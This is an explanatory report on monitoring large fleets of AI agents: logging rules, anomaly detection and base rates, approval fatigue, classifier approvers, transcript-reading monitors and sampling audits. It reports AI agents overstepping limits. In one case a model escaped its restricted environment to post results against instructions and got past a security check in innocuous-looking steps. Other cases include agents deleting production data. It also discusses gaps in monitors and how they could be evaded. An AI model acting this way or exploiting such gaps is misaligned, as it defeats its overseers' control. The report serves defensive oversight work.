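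A store of all transcripts also weakens the fleet's access controls. The shop may have limited each agent to a few records, but an employee who can search every transcript can see whatever any agent has read. The shop can remove card numbers and keys before it saves the text, and require a case number and a second person's approval to open a transcript. At the top level of Vought's maturity model, agencies similarly grant access to logs only when somebody needs it.

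The shop can delete a transcript and still keep a tamper-evident log if the log holds only the transcript's fingerprint and the text is stored separately, encrypted with its own key. Destroying the key makes the text unreadable but leaves the chain of fingerprints intact. After that, nobody can use the transcript to investigate the deletion, so the shop should suspend the schedule for any task under investigation.

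### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has logging rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in some regulated products. The rules would not normally cover a support agent that looks up parcels. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on sale and while it is in use, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*.

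Under the EU AI Act, the company that provides a high-risk system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. *Record keeping*, a guide to the Act, says organizations that use such a system also have a six-month minimum. The EU has postponed these rules until December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for the regulated products, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The general wording of Article 12 doesn't require a company to save every transcript or give each agent instance its own identity.

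The United States has stricter rules for its own agencies. Vought's memo covers federal systems, including those contractors run for agencies, but not national security systems or private companies' own systems. Logs must be searchable for six months, meaning analysts can use them immediately, and retrievable for a year, which allows time to fetch them from an archive.

The memo is inconsistent about the first of these periods. An appendix sets a minimum of six months, but the maturity level that agencies must reach by mid-2027 requires only three months. That level also requires an inventory of 90% of a system's hardware and software, and logs from 90% of that inventory. An agency could therefore meet both targets with logs from only 81% of a system's hardware and software, and an AI agent running on the rest might leave no record.

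The memo also requires logs that let investigators determine which identity performed an operation and which data it read, changed or destroyed. It doesn't require each AI agent to have its own identity. Under a literal reading, a log entry showing that the account `agents-prod` deleted record 30418 would meet this requirement, even if 4,000 agents share the account.

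## Can anomaly detection across a fleet find the agent that goes wrong?

The example fleet writes 24 million log entries a day, far more than people can read. *Anomaly detection* software helps them choose which ones to look at by building a statistical picture of normal behavior and flagging whatever departs from it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) contrasts this with signature detection, which looks for patterns already listed as bad. Anomaly detection may catch unlisted attacks that signatures miss, as well as an agent that misuses permissions it legitimately holds. However, much of the unusual behavior it flags is harmless, and it can miss harmful behavior that looks ordinary.

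### From log entries to an alarm

The shop first chooses *features*, which are numbers that software can calculate for every task, such as how many different resources the agent touched, its calls per minute and the amount of data it received. Another feature can score how unusual the order of calls is. If a refund often follows a customer lookup but an export of the whole customer table never has, an export after a lookup gets a high score. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a gateway can record, because a company often can't get an agent's prompts or reasoning.

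The next step is to build a *baseline*, a description of what is normal for those features. It can come from the agent's own past or from its peers. An instance that runs for ten minutes has almost no past, so its baseline has to come from the other instances of its template. In the example fleet, an average template completes 5,000 tasks a day, which is plenty for a first baseline.

The software then scores each new task. For one feature with value *x*, the usual score is

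*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the baseline's mean and *σ* its standard deviation, a measure of how widely normal values spread. For *d* features, the software can combine the scores into one distance:

*D* = √((*z*₁² + … + *z*ₙ²) / *d*), with *n* = *d*.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use this formula on thousands of numbers from inside the agent's model, and score a whole run by its most unusual step. It works the same way with three features from a log. Suppose a support agent has just finished this task:

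| Feature | Normal mean | Standard deviation | This task | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records read | 3 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Tool calls | 40 | 10 | 50 | 1 |
| Data received (kB) | 200 | 50 | 300 | 2 |

The distance is √((36 + 1 + 4) / 3), or about 3.7, compared with about 1 for a typical task. Adding more features doesn't always help. If the shop added seven features on which this task was ordinary, each with a *z* of 1, the distance would fall to about 2.2.

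Finally, the shop sets a threshold. Naagarajan and Streif use the score that only a chosen share of known successful runs exceed. If the shop accepts an alarm on one good task in 1,000 and that puts the threshold at 3.2, this task raises an alarm. Somebody then has to find out whether the agent was copying customer data or helping a family with nine accounts.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 2 of the fleet's 200,000 daily tasks are harmful, and that the detector catches 90% of harmful tasks and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will find 1.8 harmful tasks a day on average and raise about 200 false alarms. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

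P(harmful | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.00001) / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.009.

Harmful tasks are so rare that fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, even though the detector correctly clears 99.9% of harmless tasks. People tend to overlook that rarity, a mistake known as the *base-rate fallacy*. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more than improving the detection rate, since catching every harmful task would raise the share of real alarms only to 1%.

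| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 8% |
| 9 in a million | 1.8 | 50% |

Axelsson made the same calculation for a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day. One person might check them all, but Axelsson expected that person to stop taking the alarms seriously. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people lose trust in an alarm system when half its alarms are false.

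This result depends heavily on the assumption of two harmful tasks a day. If a bad update made 1% of all tasks harmful, the same detector would find 1,800 of them, and 90% of its alarms would be real. The detector is therefore useful for noticing a widespread fault, but poor at finding a single rogue task.

The result also depends on what the detector scores. If it scores every tool call, a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces 8,000 false alarms a day. If it scores each agent once a day, the same rate produces four, and with two bad agents nearly a third of the alarms would be real. But a single bad task is hard to find in a daily score. If the score averages an agent's 50 daily tasks, one task that is six standard deviations from normal shifts that average by less than one of the average's own standard deviations. If the shop instead scores each agent by its most unusual task, each agent has 50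 chances a day to raise a false alarm, and the total rises to almost 200.

Daily averages are much better at finding an agent that is slightly wrong all the time. If each of its 50 daily tasks is one standard deviation from normal in the same direction, and the tasks are independent, the daily average is about seven of its own standard deviations from normal.

A very low false-alarm rate is also hard to set accurately. At a rate of 9 in a million, about one harmless task in 111,000 should exceed the threshold, and an average template takes 22 days to complete that many tasks. One such task is too few for a good estimate, so the shop would need months of data during which the agents didn't change.

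### Experience with employees and servers

Companies have long used baselines to look for stolen logins and dishonest employees, a practice called *user-behavior analytics*. There is little good public evidence about how well this works, partly because real cases are rare and companies seldom publish them. Researchers often use the synthetic CERT insider-threat dataset instead. In 2000, Axelsson found only one rigorous experimental report on anomaly detection, and its detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for the small network.

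Later detectors are more accurate but still produce many false alarms. In *DeepParse* (2026), a detector tested on login records from production systems had an F1 score of 0.947 out of 1 but raised 96 false alarms a day. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of bad cases found.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company with 200 employees, 23 software services and about 415,000 log events a day, and added 26 types of attack. Baselines for each person, device, service and job found 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, the baselines found 7% of the attacks.

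Combining weak signals worked much better. In Canale's method, every identity has a risk score *r*, and each suspicious signal about it raises the score to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*),

where *w* is the signal's weight. Signals that occur often get less weight, and the risk halves every six hours. Three signals with a weight of 0.35 each bring the risk to 0.73, just over the alarm threshold of 0.7, although none of them would have raised an alarm alone. Together with rules tuned to ignore known harmless activity, this method found 63% of the attacks within the same limit of ten false alarms.

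The choice of baseline mattered too. Every system that kept within the limit missed the large data thefts that appeared in only one log. Canale then added a baseline for each combination of identity, database table and hour of the day, which found 29 of the 39 thefts. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alarms about nightly backups. But Canale designed the new baseline after seeing which attacks the other systems had missed, so it would probably find a smaller share of new thefts.

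Three of Canale's other results are less encouraging for large fleets. When the number of people and the traffic both grew tenfold, the share of attacks that one combined system found within the limit fell from 62% to 32%. The best system's detection rate fell from 97% to 30% on types of attack that Canale wrote after tuning the rules. The systems found the attackers within the limit only once on a real log from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which held 1.05 billion events over 58 days and included a team of authorized attackers. That log came from a single source and lacked the tables that link people to their devices, whereas the simulation had perfect records.

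### Copies as peers

Anomaly detection suits AI agents better than employees in one clear way, because agents built from the same template are easier to compare. All 100 instances of the support template have the same model, instructions and tools, whereas even two accountants have different habits, hours and duties. If one instance reads three times as many records as the other 99, a difference in role can't explain it.

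An agent's tasks may vary, however. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) also note in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* that even identical requests can lead to different sequences of calls, because agents choose their own steps. Normal behavior therefore covers a wide range, and a harmful task has to be more extreme to stand out. If the standard deviation for customer records were 3 instead of 1, the task that read nine records would have a *z* of 2 instead of 6.

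The shop can reduce this variation by comparing only tasks of the same kind, such as refunds or address changes. If a template's work is split into ten kinds, there are still 500 tasks a day per kind on average, though a rare kind might have only a handful.

Different templates need different baselines. Naagarajan and Streif tested agents that served simulated customers of an airline and a retailer. Agents that failed tended to work longer than those that succeeded on the airline tasks, but to stop slightly sooner on the retail tasks. Flagging long runs would therefore be a poor way to find the retail failures.

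### When every copy changes at once

When the shop moves its support template to a new model, all its instances change on the same day, and two models can make very different mistakes. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on the same escape-room puzzles with five models. DeepSeek-R1 always chose the right puzzle to work on next but picked the right clue only 46% of the time. GPT-5.4 picked the right clue 98% of the time but chose the right puzzle only 66% of the time. A detector that had learned what normal work looks like with one of these models would have a poor baseline for the other.

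Even a modest change can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve and the threshold is set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate. If an update moves the average one standard deviation toward the threshold, the rate rises to about 1.8%, or more than 3,600 false alarms a day if the update affects the whole fleet. The shop could spend several days collecting a new baseline after the update, but during that time it would have little protection against a fault in the update. It is safer to update a few instances first and compare them with the rest on the same day's work.

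The people an agent deals with can change as well. Naagarajan and Streif tested a detector that compared the text of each run with the text of successful runs. They measured its performance by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they replaced the model that played the customers, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.55. A detector that read the agent's internal state scored 0.78 before the change and 0.81 after, but a company that rents its model from another company usually can't see that state.

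Comparing agents with their peers can't reveal a fault that every copy shares. If a bad instruction makes every support agent read one extra customer record per task, the peer average rises from 3 to 4, and each agent still looks average. The shop can find this fault by comparing the average for all agents built from the template with the same average on earlier days. If the standard deviation is 1 record per task and the agents do 5,000 independent tasks a day, chance would typically move the daily average by only about 0.014, so a rise of 1 would stand out clearly.

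In practice the average moves more than that, because a sale or a delivery strike affects many customers at once. The comparison also can't show whether the extra record does any harm, only that something changed. Neither comparison will reveal the instruction if it has been in the template since the first day. A patient attacker can get a similar result by gradually teaching a self-learning detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal, as Axelsson warned.

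### Harm made of ordinary steps

A support agent may take exactly the same steps to issue an undeserved refund as a deserved one. If the two kinds of refund have the same features, no formula or threshold can separate them, and a detector that flags 0.1% of deserved refunds will also flag 0.1% of undeserved ones.

The shop can look for features that do differ. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) compared two kinds of features on a public benchmark of 605 normal agent sessions and 3,797 sessions with planted attacks. Using only which tools the agent called, a code for each call's arguments, and the size of the responses gave an AUROC of 0.64. Features that represented the meaning of the text going into and out of the tools raised the AUROC to between 0.89 and 0.975, depending on the method.

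These detectors were trained on more labeled attacks than a company usually has. They also flagged 7% to 19% of normal sessions, and even 7% would mean 14,000 false alarms a day in the example fleet. They most often missed the attacks that changed the least. One detector found 87% of attacks that altered both a tool's input and its output, but only 37% of those that altered just the input, for example by replacing one file path with another.

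Ma and colleagues found something similar with mistakes that agents made on their own. Detectors without labeled examples often had more trouble catching mistakes that ruined a puzzle than mistakes that didn't matter, because a fatal mistake could look reasonable at the time. Detection was barely better than chance for errors in choosing which puzzle to do next, with an average AUROC of 0.51. The first mistake in a chain was also harder to catch than the later ones it caused, so an alarm may come only after the damage has begun.

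### What the experiments on agents can prove

Some published results look much better than these. Pathak and colleagues, most of whom work at IBM, recorded over 5,000 runs of two systems, one that analyzed stocks and one that did research and wrote reports. They calculated 16 features for each run, such as its length, its duration and the number of tools it used. A detector trained only on normal runs correctly classified 96% of the stock runs and 90% of the research runs.

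Pathak and colleagues defined anomalies in a way that made them easier to detect than they would be at the shop. They counted any run that had an error, departed from an expected path, or used the same tool or agent twice. A support agent that opened two customer records would be anomalous under this definition. Longer runs are more likely to repeat a tool, so the number of steps was bound to be a good predictor. Around 60% of the runs were anomalous, so the base-rate problem hardly arose. The detector's precision and recall on the stock runs imply that it flagged about 3% of the normal ones, which would mean more than 6,000 false alarms a day in the example fleet. The anomalies it missed were mostly short runs that had gone wrong without obvious signs.

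Naagarajan and Streif calculate what share of their detector's alarms would be real if failures were rarer. If it flags 10% of good runs, a quarter of its alarms are real when 5% of runs fail, but only 6% when 1% fail. At the example fleet's rate of two failures in 200,000 runs, it would raise 20,000 alarms a day, and about one would be real. They recommend using the detector's scores to decide which runs people should review first.

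Few of the tests use agents doing real work. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) mostly uses simulated workflows with four types of injected fault, including sudden jumps in cost and agents that stray from their instructions. It also uses two weeks of logs, containing 8,400 events, from one office assistant in production. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest real deployment, at Uber, which monitored more than 10,000 agent sessions a day on over 7,200 computers. The system uses language models to read each session instead of a statistical baseline, but its results show what reviewers face in practice. Analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% correctly flagged activity that was harmless, mostly Uber's own security staff testing the defenses.

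| Study | Data | Source of the bad cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | Over 5,000 runs of two test systems | Agents' own errors, repetitions and wrong turns | 96% and 90% accuracy, trained on normal runs only |
| Naagarajan and Streif | 660 runs with simulated customers | Agents' own failures | AUROC 0.79, trained on successful runs only |
| Ma and colleagues | 17,180 actions in artificial puzzles | Agents' own mistakes | Best AUROC 0.60 with no training examples, 0.70 with normal ones only, 0.88 with labeled mistakes |
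| Zavrak | 4,402 benchmark sessions | Planted attacks | AUROC 0.89 to 0.975, with 7% to 19% of normal sessions flagged |
| Li and colleagues | Over 10,000 real sessions a day | Real incidents and internal security tests | 49% of alerts false |

The share of Uber's alerts that are real is far higher than the example fleet's 0.9%. One likely reason is that the most common real problem, employees and agents exposing passwords and keys, happens fairly often. Li and colleagues describe most other kinds of attack as exceedingly rare, and the 34% figure is weak evidence of how well the system finds those.

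None of the benchmark tests is large enough to demonstrate a false-alarm rate of 9 in a million. To be 95% sure of a rate that low, a researcher would have to run the detector on about 333,000 harmless tasks with no false alarms. The example fleet completes that many in less than two days, so the shop could measure its own false-alarm rate better than any of these studies could. It would have much more trouble measuring how many harmful tasks the detector misses, since it has only two a day and doesn't know which they are. It could plant harmless test cases, such as an agent with orders to read records it doesn't need, and count how many the detector finds, but this would measure detection only for the kinds of misbehavior somebody thought to imitate.

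### Patterns that appear only across the fleet

Some problems are obvious only when activity is added up across the fleet. Suppose that in a normal hour each of the 4,000 agents has a 1% chance of reading the payments ledger. About 40 agents will read it, with a standard deviation of about 6 if they act independently. Then a supplier adds a hidden instruction to a product file that many agents use, and 80 more agents each read the ledger once in the same hour. Each read is permitted and not very unusual for a single agent, but the total of 120 is almost 13 standard deviations above normal.

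Counting by resource also eases the base-rate problem. With one total per hour for each of 200 resources, the shop checks 4,800 totals a day instead of 200,000 tasks. A 0.1% false-alarm rate then means about five false alarms a day. With a signal this strong, the shop could set the threshold much higher and have almost none.

Work that passes between agents can produce similar patterns. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a customer's problem that goes from general support to technical support, to account management, back to technical support and back to account management. The numbers of cases that each team's agents solve, approve or pass on stay within their usual range, so separate monitoring systems detect nothing unusual. Only someone who follows the case through all five steps can see that nobody is solving it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*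 (2026) notes that when several agents reach a decision together, no single log contains all the reasoning behind it.

Canale's simulation provides some evidence that linking records helps. When one identity looked suspicious, the system passed 40% of that signal's weight to the identities and machines connected to it. With the same attacks and signals, this raised the share of attacks found, with at most ten false alarms a day, from 62% to 81% for attacks that spanned two or more parts of the company's systems. It made little difference for attacks confined to one part (63% and 66%).

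The same method might work less well for agents, because they share so many resources. Canale had to stop signals from spreading through anything with more than 150 connections, since a busy server would otherwise make everything near it look suspicious. In the example fleet, 4,000 agents hold 40,000 entitlements to 200 resources, so the average resource has 200 agents connected to it. Under Canale's limit, suspicion could not spread from one agent to another through an average resource. The shop would need to link agents more narrowly, for example when two agents read the same customer's record or worked on the same task.

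Totals also vary more than in the ledger example, because agents don't act independently. If a payment processor fails, hundreds of support agents will legitimately check the ledger within minutes. The shop can reduce false alarms by comparing the total with the same hour in earlier weeks and checking it against a list of known outages, sales and updates, but some will remain.

An alarm about a total also identifies the resource but not the agents responsible. In the ledger example, 120 agents read the ledger that hour. About 40 did so as part of their normal work, and the other 80 or so were following the supplier's instruction. To tell them apart, a person or a program has to review what the agents were doing.

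## Can monitoring of the whole fleet replace review of each agent?

Finding out which of those 120 agents followed the supplier's instruction requires checking them one at a time. An *individual review* is a check of one agent's permissions, proposed action or past record, by a person or a model. *Fleet-wide oversight* uses totals, patterns and samples instead of examining every agent. It costs far less, so a company with thousands of agents would like to know how much individual review it can give up.

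### What a full review would take

A company can review an agent by approving or refusing each step before the agent takes it, by checking regularly whether the agent still needs its entitlements, or by reading the record of a task afterward. The table estimates how much work each kind of review would take if people did it for the whole example fleet. The times per item are guesses.

| Review | Items | Time per item | Total |
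|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every tool call | 8 million a day | 10 seconds | 22,000 hours a day, or about 2,780 people |
| Checking every entitlement | 40,000 a quarter | 30 seconds | 333 hours a quarter |
| Reading every transcript | 200,000 a day | 5 minutes | 16,700 hours a day, or about 2,080 people |

The shop has 1,000 employees, so it couldn't approve every call or read every transcript even if they did nothing else.

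At 30 seconds per entitlement, the review would take 333 hours a quarter, or about two-thirds of one person's working time. But 30 seconds is only long enough to read the agent's name and the permission and click "keep". Finding out whether a translation agent still needs the payments ledger might mean asking two colleagues. At ten minutes per entitlement, the review would take about 6,700 hours a quarter, or 13 people working full time. On average, they would also see each template's ten entitlements 100 times, once for each instance.

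Reviewing the templates' 400 entitlements makes more sense and would take 67 hours a quarter at ten minutes each. Software can compare every instance's permissions with its template's each night and list the differences for somebody to explain. Together, the review and the comparison cover all 40,000 entitlements, as long as the instances get their permissions from the templates.

Monitoring what agents do can't replace reviewing each agent's permissions, because a permission that no agent uses doesn't appear in any transcript. Microsoft's old test application had far too much access before the intruders arrived, and monitoring only its activity would have revealed little until they used that access.

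### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve only the risky calls would reduce the work, but people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. This is *approval fatigue*, which NIST calls consent fatigue. Anthropic has published the most data on it, from its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

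Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans but 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But people also reject plans because they would rather do the job another way, so closer reading explains at most part of the gap.

In a more direct experiment from the same post, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

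Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and people guarding their own work would probably do better. Low stakes are less likely to explain the drop during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. However, people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could account for some of the drop.

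Human reviewers did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved actions one by one let through 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%). Each participant could see several such actions, which gives a person more reason to keep reading than a single bad prompt in a long session.

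The same study also tested having users write a policy in advance instead of answering prompts. In the first randomized sample, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval did. Only 16 people were in the policy group, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. Still, a company shouldn't assume that rules its employees write will block as much overreach as the prompts they replace.

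Interviews and incident reports help explain why people stop reading. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. The study warns that a system which learns from past approvals could therefore mistake fatigue for trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

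Sending reviewers more requests can therefore make review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and compares a guard that interrupts a reviewer five times with one that interrupts hundreds of times. The reviewer reads the five requests carefully but approves a malicious one near the end of the longer series. This comes from a model of fatigue, not a test on people, but it fits the decline among Anthropic's testers. If one tool call in 1,000 in the example fleet needed approval, 20 approvers would each get 400 requests a day. If they behaved like those testers, then for most of the day they would catch about one dangerous request in 20.

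Even an alert approver may not have enough information, because an action may not contain what a person needs to know to judge it (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). For example, when two agents each try to buy the one item that a user authorized, both requests look fine to an approver who sees them separately.

A company can measure whether its approvers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting proposals that contain a serious error and blocking them from taking effect if someone approves them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks and choosing reviewers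 who don't benefit from the work they approve, which would rule out a sales manager whose bonus depends on the agent's orders.

### A model as the approver

Anthropic's auto mode gives most of the approver's job to another model. Fixed rules allow edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. For other actions, such as running a command or contacting a website, a classifier decides beforehand whether to block them. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. If it decides to block, a second stage reasons about the same evidence and can reverse that decision.

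| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An agent takes an overeager action when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The second stage removes about 95% of the needless blocks but lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. The 17% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

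If the same rates held for every call in the example fleet, the fast filter alone would block 680,000 harmless calls a day, and the two stages together would block 32,000. Most of those blocks wouldn't need a person to step in. The agent receives the classifier's reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task, though it may also ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals.

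The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or the results its tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't mislead it, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. But if an agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't approved overwriting the project's history.

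In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so a person clicking through prompts after the classifier would have raised the detection rate to 89.6%. That is a strong argument against keeping the old prompts as a second check, though the experiment didn't measure what a careful reviewer would add.

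Other evidence for the classifier is weaker. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant malicious instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the newest models without it, so the test gives little evidence of what the classifier added. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic reported.

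In auto mode, a classifier replaces the person in most individual reviews, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The classifier judges one agent's action at a time, so auto mode isn't fleet-wide oversight.

### A model that reads every record

The same is true of a model that reads transcripts. Unlike a statistical detector, it can often tell a deserved refund from an undeserved one, because it reads the customer's messages. It does the work of the 2,080 human readers, so the useful questions are how much it misses, how quickly it works and what it costs.

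OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes such a system for the coding agents its own staff use. A model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session after it ended, including the agent's tool calls and written reasoning. Over five months, it reviewed tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of what an agent saw and did) and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic.

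If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, that is at most one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories. At that rate, the example fleet would produce up to ten alerts a day, which one person could investigate. That is far fewer than the 200 false alarms a day from the statistical detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. However, a support agent's work is different from a programmer's and might produce more alerts.

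A low number of alerts could also mean that the monitor misses a lot. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own, plus cases they hadn't reported. One reader objected that this was a weak test, because employees report only what they notice, and asked how OpenAI had tested the monitor against behavior designed to evade it. The comparison can't reveal anything that both the monitor and the employees miss.

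One of the system's developers replied that a model would first have to think of such an evasion. The developer expected the monitor to detect the planning, because current models seemed unable to control their written reasoning, and added that testing the monitor with simulated attacks was a high priority. Another reader doubted that a model would report on a copy of itself, and learned that OpenAI reviews each trajectory several times with different models, including older ones.

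The first reply depends on models writing down what they intend, which they now do less reliably. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's written reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI says in its safety overview that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor. Astra may well behave better, but it could also have received fewer flags because its reasoning is harder to monitor.

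By July, OpenAI had also found problems with judging an agent's steps one by one. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI told the model to post the results of a public benchmark only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and submitted them there instead. In another case, it got around a security check with a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

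OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the model's whole trajectory as it works. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to look. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company judged the misses to be low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop had it not timed out. OpenAI gives no detection rate, so the replay shows an improvement but not how good the monitor is.

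This kind of monitoring is expensive for software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. If each task in the example fleet cost $0.50 to run, monitoring would cost $20,000 a day. Human readers paid $30 an hour would cost $500,000 a day.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), an October update, describes how monitoring is now divided into stages. *Activation probes*, small detectors that read a model's internal state, run first. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow, and people respond at the end. Each later stage takes more resources than the probes, so it makes sense to use it on fewer cases. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report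 that outside testing of the system as it stood in July found gaps in its coverage. OpenAI's own checks, according to the October update, include tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic.

### What a random sample can establish

An audit of unflagged records addresses the objection about missed cases most directly. The shop can choose transcripts at random, have people read them carefully and count the violations. If a share *p* of all tasks are violations, the chance that *n* random transcripts contain none is

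(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the shop reads *n* transcripts and finds nothing wrong, the largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. At that *p*, the chance of finding nothing wrong is 5%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Clean transcripts | Violation rate is probably below | Violations per day this would allow | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 | 25 hours |
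| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 | 2,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2 | 25,000 hours |

Reviewing a sample of 300 tasks is a good way to find common faults. If support agents read a record they don't need in 2% of tasks, the sample would contain about six cases, and the chance of seeing none is about one in 400. But if only two tasks in 200,000 are harmful, the sample has a 0.3% chance of including either. To show that the rate is as low as 1 in 100,000, people would have to read the fleet's entire output for a day and a half.

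The bound also assumes that the readers recognize every violation. If they miss half, 300 clean transcripts show only that the rate is probably below 2%. A sample of 300 transcripts from the whole fleet includes seven or eight from an average template, too few to reveal much about any one template. Reading 300 from each of the 40 templates would take 1,000 hours.

Planted test cases are better than a random sample for measuring how well a monitor detects rare violations. If an organization plants 100 harmful transcripts and the monitor finds 90, its detection rate for cases of that kind is probably between 80% and 95%. A random sample is still useful because it can reveal kinds of misbehavior that the planted cases don't include.

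### Damage that monitoring can catch in time

Monitoring records after agents act can replace approving actions in advance only if the organization can detect a bad action, decide what to do and undo the damage before it becomes permanent. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something worrying. For the most urgent alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That could take an hour, long enough for an average agent in the example fleet to make 83 more calls.

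Monitoring that takes an hour to catch a problem is fast enough for a wrong address on an order that ships tomorrow. It would have been too slow to help PocketOS, whose agent deleted the production data in nine seconds, or Cloudflare, whose support cases the Drift attacker copied in just over three minutes.

The shop can often replace approval with monitoring by making an action slower or reversible. Once Railway began holding deletions for 48 hours, a monitor that took an hour to catch one could still save the data. The shop could hold emails to new outside addresses for an hour, or wait a day before sending the first payment to a changed bank account. These delays don't suit every job, since a customer locked out of her account can't wait until tomorrow.

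Data theft is the hardest case because once the data has left, a delay no longer helps and the theft can't be undone. The organization has to check data before sending it, using a rule, a model or a person.

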